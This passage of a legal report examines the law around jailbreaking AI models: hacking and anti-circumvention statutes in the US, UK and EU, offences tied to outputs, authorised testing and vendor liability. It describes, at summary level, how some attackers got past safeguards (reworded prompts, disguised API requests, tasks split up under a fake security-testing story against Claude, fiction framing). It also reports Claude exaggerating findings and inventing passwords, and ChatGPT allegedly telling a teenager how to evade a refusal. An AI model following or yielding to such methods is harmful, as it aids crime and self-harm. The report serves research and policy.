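| The vendor bans her | She may lose her fees | Her permission may end | Nothing changes |
| She opens a second account | Another breach, if the terms exclude banned users | A real risk | Probably no violation, because she used valid details |
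| She publishes the paper | Breach only if she has agreed to keep the findings secret | No violation, because publishing is not access | Probably no violation |

Opening the second account carries the most legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court that later decided *hiQ* held that breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. But Power Ventures had also ignored a letter telling it to stop and had evaded Facebook's block on its IP addresses. The court held that Power Ventures' access after the letter was without authorisation.

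A notice closing the researcher's account could have the same effect as that letter, depending on its wording. If it bars her personally from the service, she will struggle to argue that she had permission to come back. *hiQ* doesn't help her much, because the profiles in that case were open to anyone and the chatbot requires a login. If the notice only closes one account for unusual activity, she has a better case, especially since the vendor accepted her new registration under her real name. Using a false name would suggest she knew she wasn't welcome.

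Section 1201 treats the same act differently. Most of the district courts that had considered the question held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even if the user has no right to them. The Register relied on those rulings, adding that she was not endorsing the practice, only finding that it fell outside this statute.

The Justice Department's policy probably protects the researcher from federal charges, because she was testing a safeguard against malware and took care not to spread the results. If she had been testing for racial bias, her protection would depend on whether prosecutors read the word "security" broadly. In either case, the vendor could still sue under the CFAA, but it would have to show a minimum loss, which can include the cost of investigating her.

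She could avoid most of this risk by stopping once the vendor bans her. She could then ask the vendor for permission to continue, or repeat the experiment on an open-weight model she runs herself. Borrowing a colleague's account would be no safer than opening a new one, and could get the colleague banned as well.

Publishing is the researcher's safest choice, unless she has joined a bounty programme that requires secrecy. Section 1201 also bans distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention, and the exemptions granted every three years do not apply to that ban. If jailbreak prompts don't circumvent anything, a program that generates them shouldn't count as a circumvention tool, but the doubts about suffixes and system prompts apply here too. Researchers commonly leave out the harmful answers. The studies that the Register reviewed added warnings, shortened the answers or printed only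 a few examples. Leaving out harmful answers also helps the researcher avoid a separate legal risk, because some outputs are illegal to produce or share whatever the purpose.

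## Research outside the United States, and outputs no one may lawfully produce

Researchers have less legal protection in Britain than in the United States. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* contains no defence for research, and British courts have not narrowed it as the US Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren*. According to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, Parliament passed the Act in response to a hacking incident involving the Duke of Edinburgh.

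### Unauthorised access in Britain

Section 1 makes it an offence to use a computer to try to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the attempt caused damage or succeeded.

Good motives are not a legal defence. In 2005, a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant. He had donated to a tsunami appeal online, feared that the website was fraudulent, and tested whether he could reach parts that were closed to the public. The judge expressed regret but fined him.

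A person has authority if she controls that kind of access or has consent for it from someone who does. In 1999, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her but had opened others. It held that permission to see some data did not extend to other data of the same type.

A vendor could therefore argue that it agreed only to ordinary conversation with its chatbot, not to attempts to defeat the safeguards. As in the United States, the researcher has a good reply for an ordinary jailbreak, because she used only the program she was allowed to use. Her reply is weaker if she extracts a hidden system prompt or returns after a ban. A researcher in the UK couldn't avoid the Act by testing an American company's model instead, because the Act applies if either the user or the computer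 is in the UK.

Section 3A makes it an offence to make or supply an "article", which includes programs and data, intending someone to use it for an offence under the Act, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. A list of jailbreak prompts is data, but if jailbreaking isn't unauthorised access, the list is not a tool for committing that offence. The output of the prompts can be a greater legal risk. A researcher who gets a chatbot to write working malware and posts the full code may be supplying an article that she believes criminals will use.

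### The promised reform

Security researchers have campaigned for a defence since 2020. Labour proposed one in opposition, but in January 2025 its science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected similar amendments because he thought criminals could exploit them. By December, that position had changed. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for people who find and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign (2025), which lobbies for the change.

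Parliament has since debated the idea several times without enacting it. In February 2026, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed requiring ministers to review the need for a research defence within 12 months of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)). The same day, Jarvis told Parliament that the government was still refining its proposal and wanted strong safeguards against misuse (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Members of the House of Lords proposed a defence as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then withdrew it, as is usual at committee stage (CyberUp Campaign's *CMA Amendments to Crime and Policing Bill withdrawn at Committee Stage*).

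In May 2026, the government promised to update the Act through a National Security Bill. It had not published a draft, and The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* pointed out that the bill might focus on new investigative powers instead of a research defence. In July, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the bill as "forthcoming".

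The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which came into force that month, is a different law that targets organisations working for hostile states, as Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) explains. Researchers in December 2026 should assume that the 1990 offences still apply, because even a published bill gives no legal protection until it is in force.

CyberUp wants courts to consider whether the benefits of the research outweighed the harm, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to limit the risks, what she intended, and whether she was competent to do the work. A defence based on these factors would suit jailbreak research fairly well because it doesn't depend on the kind of flaw the researcher is looking for. A defence limited to "vulnerabilities" could exclude someone testing a chatbot for racial bias, as the Justice Department's policy may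 do in the United States.

### One European directive and several national laws

The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets minimum standards for national criminal law. Member states must punish intentional access "without right" when the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. They must also punish anyone who makes or distributes tools designed mainly for such offences and intends the tools to be used that way.

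The directive's introductory text is unusually helpful to jailbreakers. Under it, breaking terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access was unauthorised, and neither should testing a company's security at its request. But this text only guides interpretation, and countries may pass stricter laws than the directive requires.

In Germany, section 202a of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who overcomes special protection to access data not meant for them. The maximum sentence is three years. Section 202c covers preparation, including making or distributing programs intended for the offence. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court read this provision narrowly, so a security tool is not illegal merely because criminals could also use it.

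A recent case shows how little protection German researchers have had. A programmer was investigating a fault for a customer of the company Modern Solution. He found a password stored in plain text in the company's software and used it to open a database, which also held other customers' data. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined him €3,000, and in November a higher court upheld the conviction.

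That is very different from typing a prompt into one's own account. Section 202a concerns data that already exists, so it fits the extraction of a hidden system prompt better than an ordinary jailbreak.

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry drafted an exemption for people who look for security flaws in order to report them. The governing coalition collapsed days later, and parliament did not pass the draft before the next election. The CyberUp campaign lists Germany among the countries that protect researchers, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). If the campaign was relying on that draft, it overstates the protection Germany offers.

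Portugal has gone further with a 2025 decree that can exempt good-faith security work from punishment even without the system owner's explicit permission. The researcher must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid harmful methods such as installing malware, and delete any data within 10 days of the fix. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot could meet most of these conditions, but reporting could be difficult because several large vendors have no proper channel for jailbreaks. It is also uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

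### A duty to test is not permission to test

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. This requirement, in Article 55, applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 binds the provider. It does not by itself permit outsiders to attack the model, and it does not change the provider's terms of service or national hacking laws. Researchers can evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf only if the Commission appoints them as independent experts.

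The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives outsiders a larger role. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. They also agree to give selected evaluators free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards.

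The Code includes a safe harbour for those evaluators. A signatory promises not to retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing the results, either in court or by technical means such as closing accounts. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

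This is close to what Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and far more generous than the secrecy terms of the bug bounties. But the company still chooses the evaluators, so a hobbyist it hasn't chosen gets no clear protection. Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared in 2025. A public prosecutor could also still apply a national law despite the promises, although the company's permission would usually make the access authorised.

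### When the output itself is the offence

The legal risks discussed so far come from how a researcher gets past a safeguard. Creating, keeping or sharing some outputs is also legally risky, even if she runs the model on her own computer. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. The law on terrorist material and weapons information depends much more on purpose, so calling all three absolutely forbidden is misleading.

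| Output | Main UK law | Main US law | Effect of a research purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1 | 18 U.S.C. 2252A and 1466A | No general exception for making them |
| Information useful to terrorists | Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | A UK defence for academic research; the US offence requires a criminal purpose or knowledge of one |
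| Nuclear weapons or enrichment information | Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, section 80, and its 2004 regulations | Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2274 | No general permission to disclose it |

Britain's 1978 Act covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made. British courts treat downloading an indecent image as making one, so generating one with an AI model almost certainly counts too. In 2000 the High Court accepted that academic research could in principle qualify for the Act's "legitimate reason" defence, but that defence covers possessing or showing an image, not making one. A separate, narrow defence covers people who had to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a model tester would have to prove that this was necessary.

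Text can also be illegal. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 forbids possessing material that gives advice on sexually abusing children, which a jailbroken chatbot could write. This offence does have a defence of legitimate reason.

In the United States, section 2252A covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones and images altered to show an identifiable child. A defendant may escape conviction over the first kind by proving that nobody used a real child to make the image. Section 1466A covers obscene images even if the child doesn't exist. Neither section exempts research. A limited defence to possession covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It could help a tester who gets such an image by accident, but not one who sets out to measure how often a model produces them.

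Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Saving a jailbroken model's bomb-making instructions in a results file could qualify. Since 2019, the Act has stated that academic research and journalism can be reasonable excuses. Once a defendant produces evidence of such a purpose, the prosecution must disprove it. An amateur researcher can still argue that she had a reasonable excuse, but the Act doesn't list amateur research as one. The Terrorism Act 2006 separately criminalises spreading terrorist publications, so sharing material can be an offence even if keeping it is lawful.

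American law is less strict about collecting information. Section 842(p) covers teaching or distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological ones, if the person intends it to help a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. Most researchers who ask a model dangerous biology questions therefore don't commit this offence, though they might if they emailed the answers to someone who was obviously planning such a crime.

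Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act restricts data about their design regardless of who worked it out. In 1979, a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A criminal conviction requires intent to harm the United States or help another country, or reason to believe that disclosure would do so. In Britain, the 2001 Act lets ministers prohibit the disclosure of information about uranium enrichment, which they did in 2004.

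### Authorised testing for child abuse imagery

A developer needs to know whether its image model can produce child abuse imagery, but the most direct test could be a crime because making such images is banned. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out these tests. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

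The scheme would give legal protection only to designated testers who met its conditions. The government planned to have experts in AI and child safety design safeguards to keep illegal material from leaking, protect sensitive data and look after the testers. A university researcher who took the same precautions without being designated would not be protected.

The government introduced the proposal as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, now the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act's passage does not by itself authorise anyone to generate these images. Prospective testers need confirmation that the scheme is in operation and that their organisation has been designated. Without both, they should assume that the ordinary offences apply in full.

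### Testing without the forbidden output

Researchers can often study how a jailbreak works without producing anything illegal by using a harmless request instead of a dangerous one. For example, Russinovich and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 produce a swear word, and Zhu and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax mostly with exam questions.

A substitute output such as swearing is less useful for testing a safety classifier, because a filter trained to detect chemical weapons won't flag it. A researcher with her own model can train a filter to protect something harmless, such as the name of the murderer in a detective novel, and then attack the filter. She will learn about the defence method, but not how well a particular vendor has applied it to weapons.

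Testers can also stop the model after its first few words, which may show whether it has begun to comply before it gives any useful detail. But some successful jailbreaks in Franco's tests opened with a refusal, so a short extract can mislead. For images, testers may be able to disconnect the image generator and check only whether the input filter blocks the written request.

Researchers can also look for illegal material in training data without viewing it or generating new images. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a huge public dataset used to train image models, for digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Child-protection organisations with the authority to examine the suspected matches confirmed more than 1,000.

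When a study produces dangerous text, the usual precautions are to encrypt it, restrict and record who opens it, and delete it once the results have been checked. Leaving working prompts and harmful details out of the published paper reduces the risk of a charge for sharing, but making an illegal image is still an offence, and secure storage is no defence where the law forbids possession.

A record of the research purpose also lets a student show from the start what sensitive material is for. In 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham, over an al-Qaeda training manual he had downloaded for his research. They held him for several days and released him without charge. Universities UK later advised universities to register research on sensitive material and store the material on secure university systems instead of personal computers.

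Institutional review helps with these decisions, but many American ethics boards review only research on human subjects and may decide that prompting a model is outside their scope. A jailbreak study may therefore also need review by a security specialist and a lawyer. Their approval is useful evidence of good faith, but a university can't exempt researchers from criminal law.

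## What the law does about misuse

If someone uses a jailbroken model's answer to help commit a crime, prosecutors can usually charge them with that crime. It makes little difference whether they had to trick the model to get the answer.

The law treats the jailbreak, its use, its sale and the vendor's responsibility as separate matters. Suppose a reader gets a publisher's chatbot to reveal the murderer in a forthcoming novel, then threatens to post the name on publication day unless he is paid. Getting the name out of the chatbot is probably only a breach of its terms, but the threat is blackmail however he learned the name. Someone else might sell stolen logins for the reviewers' version of the chatbot, which discusses endings freely, and the author might then sue the publisher for protecting the ending poorly.

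Most of the laws in the cases below are much older than chatbots. Japan's malware offence dates from 2011 and Section 1201 from 1998, and the CFAA is older still. None of them mentions AI safeguards, so lawyers have to fit jailbreaks into rules written for viruses, DVDs and computer break-ins.

### What the user does with the answer

In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, of creating a computer virus with generative AI. He was the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving the technology, according to press reports relayed by *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024). The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison.

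Hayashi's program was meant to encrypt a victim's data and demand cryptocurrency, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). Japanese law makes it a crime to create, without a good reason, such a program to run on someone else's computer. Prosecutors therefore didn't have to prove that anyone had been attacked or how Hayashi had persuaded the chatbots to help.

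Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that the man kept rephrasing his prompts to get past the safeguards and finished the code in under six hours, so he may well have jailbroken the AI tools he used. But this is a press account, and the court could convict him without deciding whether it was true. The Japan Times (2024) reports that he used free online tools and combined their output. He did this in March 2023, when rewording a request was much more likely to work than it is on the best-protected models of 2026.

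The sentence is also a poor guide to the penalty for AI-written malware. The malware offence carries at most three years, but prosecutors asked for four, so they must have been considering other conduct too. Protos reports that Hayashi had also impersonated people to buy SIM cards.

An American prosecutor would have found it harder to bring a case over the malware alone, because federal law has no general offence of writing a virus. The CFAA punishes people who use one to damage a computer, or who attempt or conspire to do so, and code that has never left its author's laptop may not amount to an attempt. Britain's offence of making an "article" for use in computer crime is closer to Japan's.

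In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of logging in to other people's Rakuten Mobile accounts and obtaining phone lines to resell. They had reportedly used ChatGPT to improve their program. Logging in to someone else's account is illegal in Japan regardless of who or what wrote the code, so the case did not depend on a jailbreak.

A jailbreak can still matter as evidence. A user might get one dangerous answer by accident or out of idle curiosity, but one who rewords a refused request twenty times will find it harder to claim that he didn't know what he was asking for. The record of those prompts may not last, though. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) against a group of alleged resellers, the company says it normally keeps prompts and outputs from its Azure OpenAI Service for up to 30 days. Police who start investigating later may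 have to rely on the suspect's own devices.

### Selling stolen access

Microsoft calls the group in that lawsuit Storm-2139. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Each customer's software sends an API key, a secret string that works like a password, to identify the customer. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images. It alleges that the group stole the keys, built software that let other people use them, and produced thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

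According to the complaint, the software had two parts. One gave users a simple screen for requesting images. It also tried to stop Azure from rewriting their prompts, which Azure does partly for safety, and told users when a filter had rejected a request. Microsoft says this feedback helped the group work out how to get past the filters. The other part relayed each request to Azure with a stolen key attached and collected the image. It could also remove the hidden data that identified the image as AI-made.

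Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users. The complaint names four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are allegations. Little of the case depends on the jailbreak, as the table shows.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Does it involve the content filters? |
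|---|---|---|
| CFAA | The defendants used stolen keys to enter computers closed to the public | No |
| Section 1201, circumvention | They used stolen keys in disguised requests, and bypassed the filters | Partly |
| Section 1201, trafficking | They supplied tools designed for circumvention | Partly |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | They distributed images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source | No |
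| RICO (organised crime) | They ran an enterprise that committed wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials | No |
| Trespass to chattels | They used and burdened Microsoft's computers without permission | No |
| Tortious interference | They drained accounts that customers had paid for | No |

Three of the unnamed defendants did not appear to have made any images that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft still sued them, because using a stolen key is unauthorised access regardless of what the user generates. This makes the CFAA claim much stronger than one against a researcher who types a jailbreak into her own account.

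The claims under Section 1201 are less certain. Microsoft seeks $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. An API key fits the statute's description of an access control well, because a customer has to supply it to use the service. But district courts have mostly ruled for the defendants in cases about borrowed login details. That may be why Microsoft also stresses that the group's software disguised and redirected its requests.

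Microsoft's argument about the filters matters more to researchers. Microsoft says the filters are partly its own copyrighted software, and that the defendants bypassed them and so reached otherwise closed parts of Azure. The Copyright Office had concluded in October 2024 that jailbreak prompts were unlikely to be circumvention. If a court accepted Microsoft's argument, a researcher who jailbroke a model could violate Section 1201 even if she used her own paid account. A court could easily avoid the question, since the stolen keys give Microsoft enough to win on other grounds.

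### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft filed the case under seal in December 2024, and the court unsealed it in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). By then a federal judge in Virginia had authorised the company to seize a website that Microsoft considered essential to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft also obtained a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, court orders that apply while a case is undecided.

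Members of the group quickly began speculating online about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. These reactions are better evidence of disruption than of deterrence, which Microsoft says they show, because the members may still start again under new names.

Microsoft first cut off the stolen access by cancelling and replacing the keys. Microsoft says the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024. It sued three months later to take down the group's infrastructure and find out who was behind it.

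Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations through June 2026, reports the seizure of the group's domains but no final judgment, damages or arrests. Local authorities took up some of the other cases on the list. Microsoft seized the websites of Fake ONNX, a phishing business, in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of Fake ONNX to two to three years in prison in February 2026.

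Criminal charges over Storm-2139 remain possible. In February 2025, Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to American and foreign police. It had identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect in case they complicated a prosecution. If the defendants abroad never appear in the civil case, the court can enter a default judgment, which would establish what they owe but probably do little to clarify whether bypassing a filter is illegal.

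Someone who sells only a jailbreak prompt is harder to prosecute than someone who also sells stolen access. Under American law, a seller who knows that a customer plans a particular crime, and means to help, can be guilty of aiding it. This rule is harder to apply to someone who sells the prompt to thousands of strangers, because most of them may only want to see whether it works. Britain's Serious Crime Act 2007 is somewhat wider, since it covers someone who assists a crime believing that another person will commit it.

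Legislators can also ban particular tools. The bill that became Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI image generator designed or adapted to produce sexual images of children. This offence covers specialised models, not prompts typed into ordinary ones. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The Act does not criminalise generating such images, and it came too late to apply to those Microsoft found in 2024.

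### Attackers whom courts can't reach

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its clients' defences. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, and said the attackers broke into a small number of their targets.

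This jailbreak is documented in that Anthropic had the conversations and described how the deception worked. But no court has tested the account, and the attribution to China is Anthropic's own. The company also said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords, so the operators had to check its work.

Breaking into the targets would violate the CFAA whether a person or a model issued the commands, but arresting anyone is difficult. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and none of them has stood trial. An indictment can still restrict where suspects travel. Belgium extradited the Chinese intelligence officer Yanjun Xu to the United States in 2018, and a court there later sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets. Officers who stay at home have little to fear from an American court, so the most immediate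 response comes from the vendor. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and passed information to the authorities.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, is training members to jailbreak models for help with repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Their statements are evidence of willingness rather than ability, and the reports don't show that a jailbroken model gave the group anything it couldn't have learned elsewhere.

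Members of Boko Haram already face terrorism charges in Nigeria and many other countries, so a further charge for jailbreaking would hardly deter them. The law has more effect on outsiders who help. The United States designated Boko Haram a terrorist organisation in 2013, and anyone who knowingly gives such a group training or expert advice can go to prison for up to 20 years. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld this ban even for people who wanted to teach designated groups peaceful skills, such as petitioning the United Nations. A jailbreaker who knowingly taught Boko Haram's members could therefore be prosecuted without proof that he wanted an attack.

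Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker stopped by one model could look for another that will help. An attacker whose account is banned can do the same, and a ban has no effect on open-weight models that attackers run themselves. Governments can restrict the model instead of the attacker, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but that also takes the model away from everyone else.

### Whether the vendor has to pay

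A victim who can't sue the attacker may sue the company whose model helped. In an American negligence case, she would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused her injury. The precautions are where the quality of the safeguards matters. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if:

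B < P × L

Suppose an extra output filter would cost a vendor $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The filter prevents an expected loss of:

(0.01 − 0.002) × $500 million = $4 million

On these invented figures, the vendor should have installed the filter. In a real case, both sides would dispute almost every number. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare disaster well, and the burden of installing the filter includes every harmless request it would block.

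A victim could avoid some of this uncertainty by pointing to what other companies do. FAR.AI's minimum standard requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" against common jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues say a developer can meet it with publicly described defences that several companies already use. A lawyer could cite the two flagship models that withstood their tests to show that better protection was practical, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak for one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard comes from a nonprofit and doesn't bind courts, and a vendor that meets it could still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most tugs didn't carry them.

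Causation may be the harder part. The vendor will argue that the attacker chose to commit the crime and deliberately defeated its safeguards. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime if the crime was foreseeable, and a vendor that pays bounties for jailbreaks can hardly claim that it didn't foresee them. But the victim also has to show that better safeguards would have prevented the harm. Those safeguards might have made no difference if the attacker could have got the same answer from a competitor's model or a library book. The severity scales use the same comparison to measure capability gain, so a low rating for capability gain would help the vendor in court.

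A vendor can also rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their services. The companies had offered the same service to everyone and had no particular connection to the attack. A model that writes a plan for an attacker does more than a website that displays his posts, but the vendor would still argue that it didn't know about him. That defence is weaker if the vendor ignored a report of the jailbreak.

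### A jailbreak as the vendor's defence

The best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies concern harm to users themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide go forward. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Treating an app as a product lets a plaintiff argue that a safer design was available without proving every element of negligence. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

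*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to a jailbreak case. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had weakened its safeguards. OpenAI replied in November that he had broken its terms, which forbid users from bypassing protective measures, and that this misuse had contributed to his death. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had told him how he could get around a refusal by presenting a request as fiction.

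Calling something a jailbreak doesn't settle who is responsible. If a user spends weeks defeating several safeguards, his own conduct looks like the main cause, but a court might reasonably decide that a safeguard was defective if a distressed teenager could get past it just by saying he was writing a story. Presenting a request as fiction has been a well-known way around refusals since 2022, so a vendor would struggle to call it unforeseeable. The user agreement also can't bind a stranger whom the user later injures, since the stranger never accepted it.

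Legislators are taking different approaches. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still argue that the user was to blame. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the test is whether the company followed its plan, not whether a jury would have found its safeguards adequate.

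SB 3444, a state bill, would limit developers' liability for mass harm traced to frontier AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 and withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Limiting liability might make vendors more willing to keep records of reported jailbreaks, because those records could do them less damage in court. But it would also remove one financial reason to fix the jailbreaks. A narrower law could protect vendors that investigate reports and fix flaws promptly, while leaving those that ignore reports open to lawsuits.
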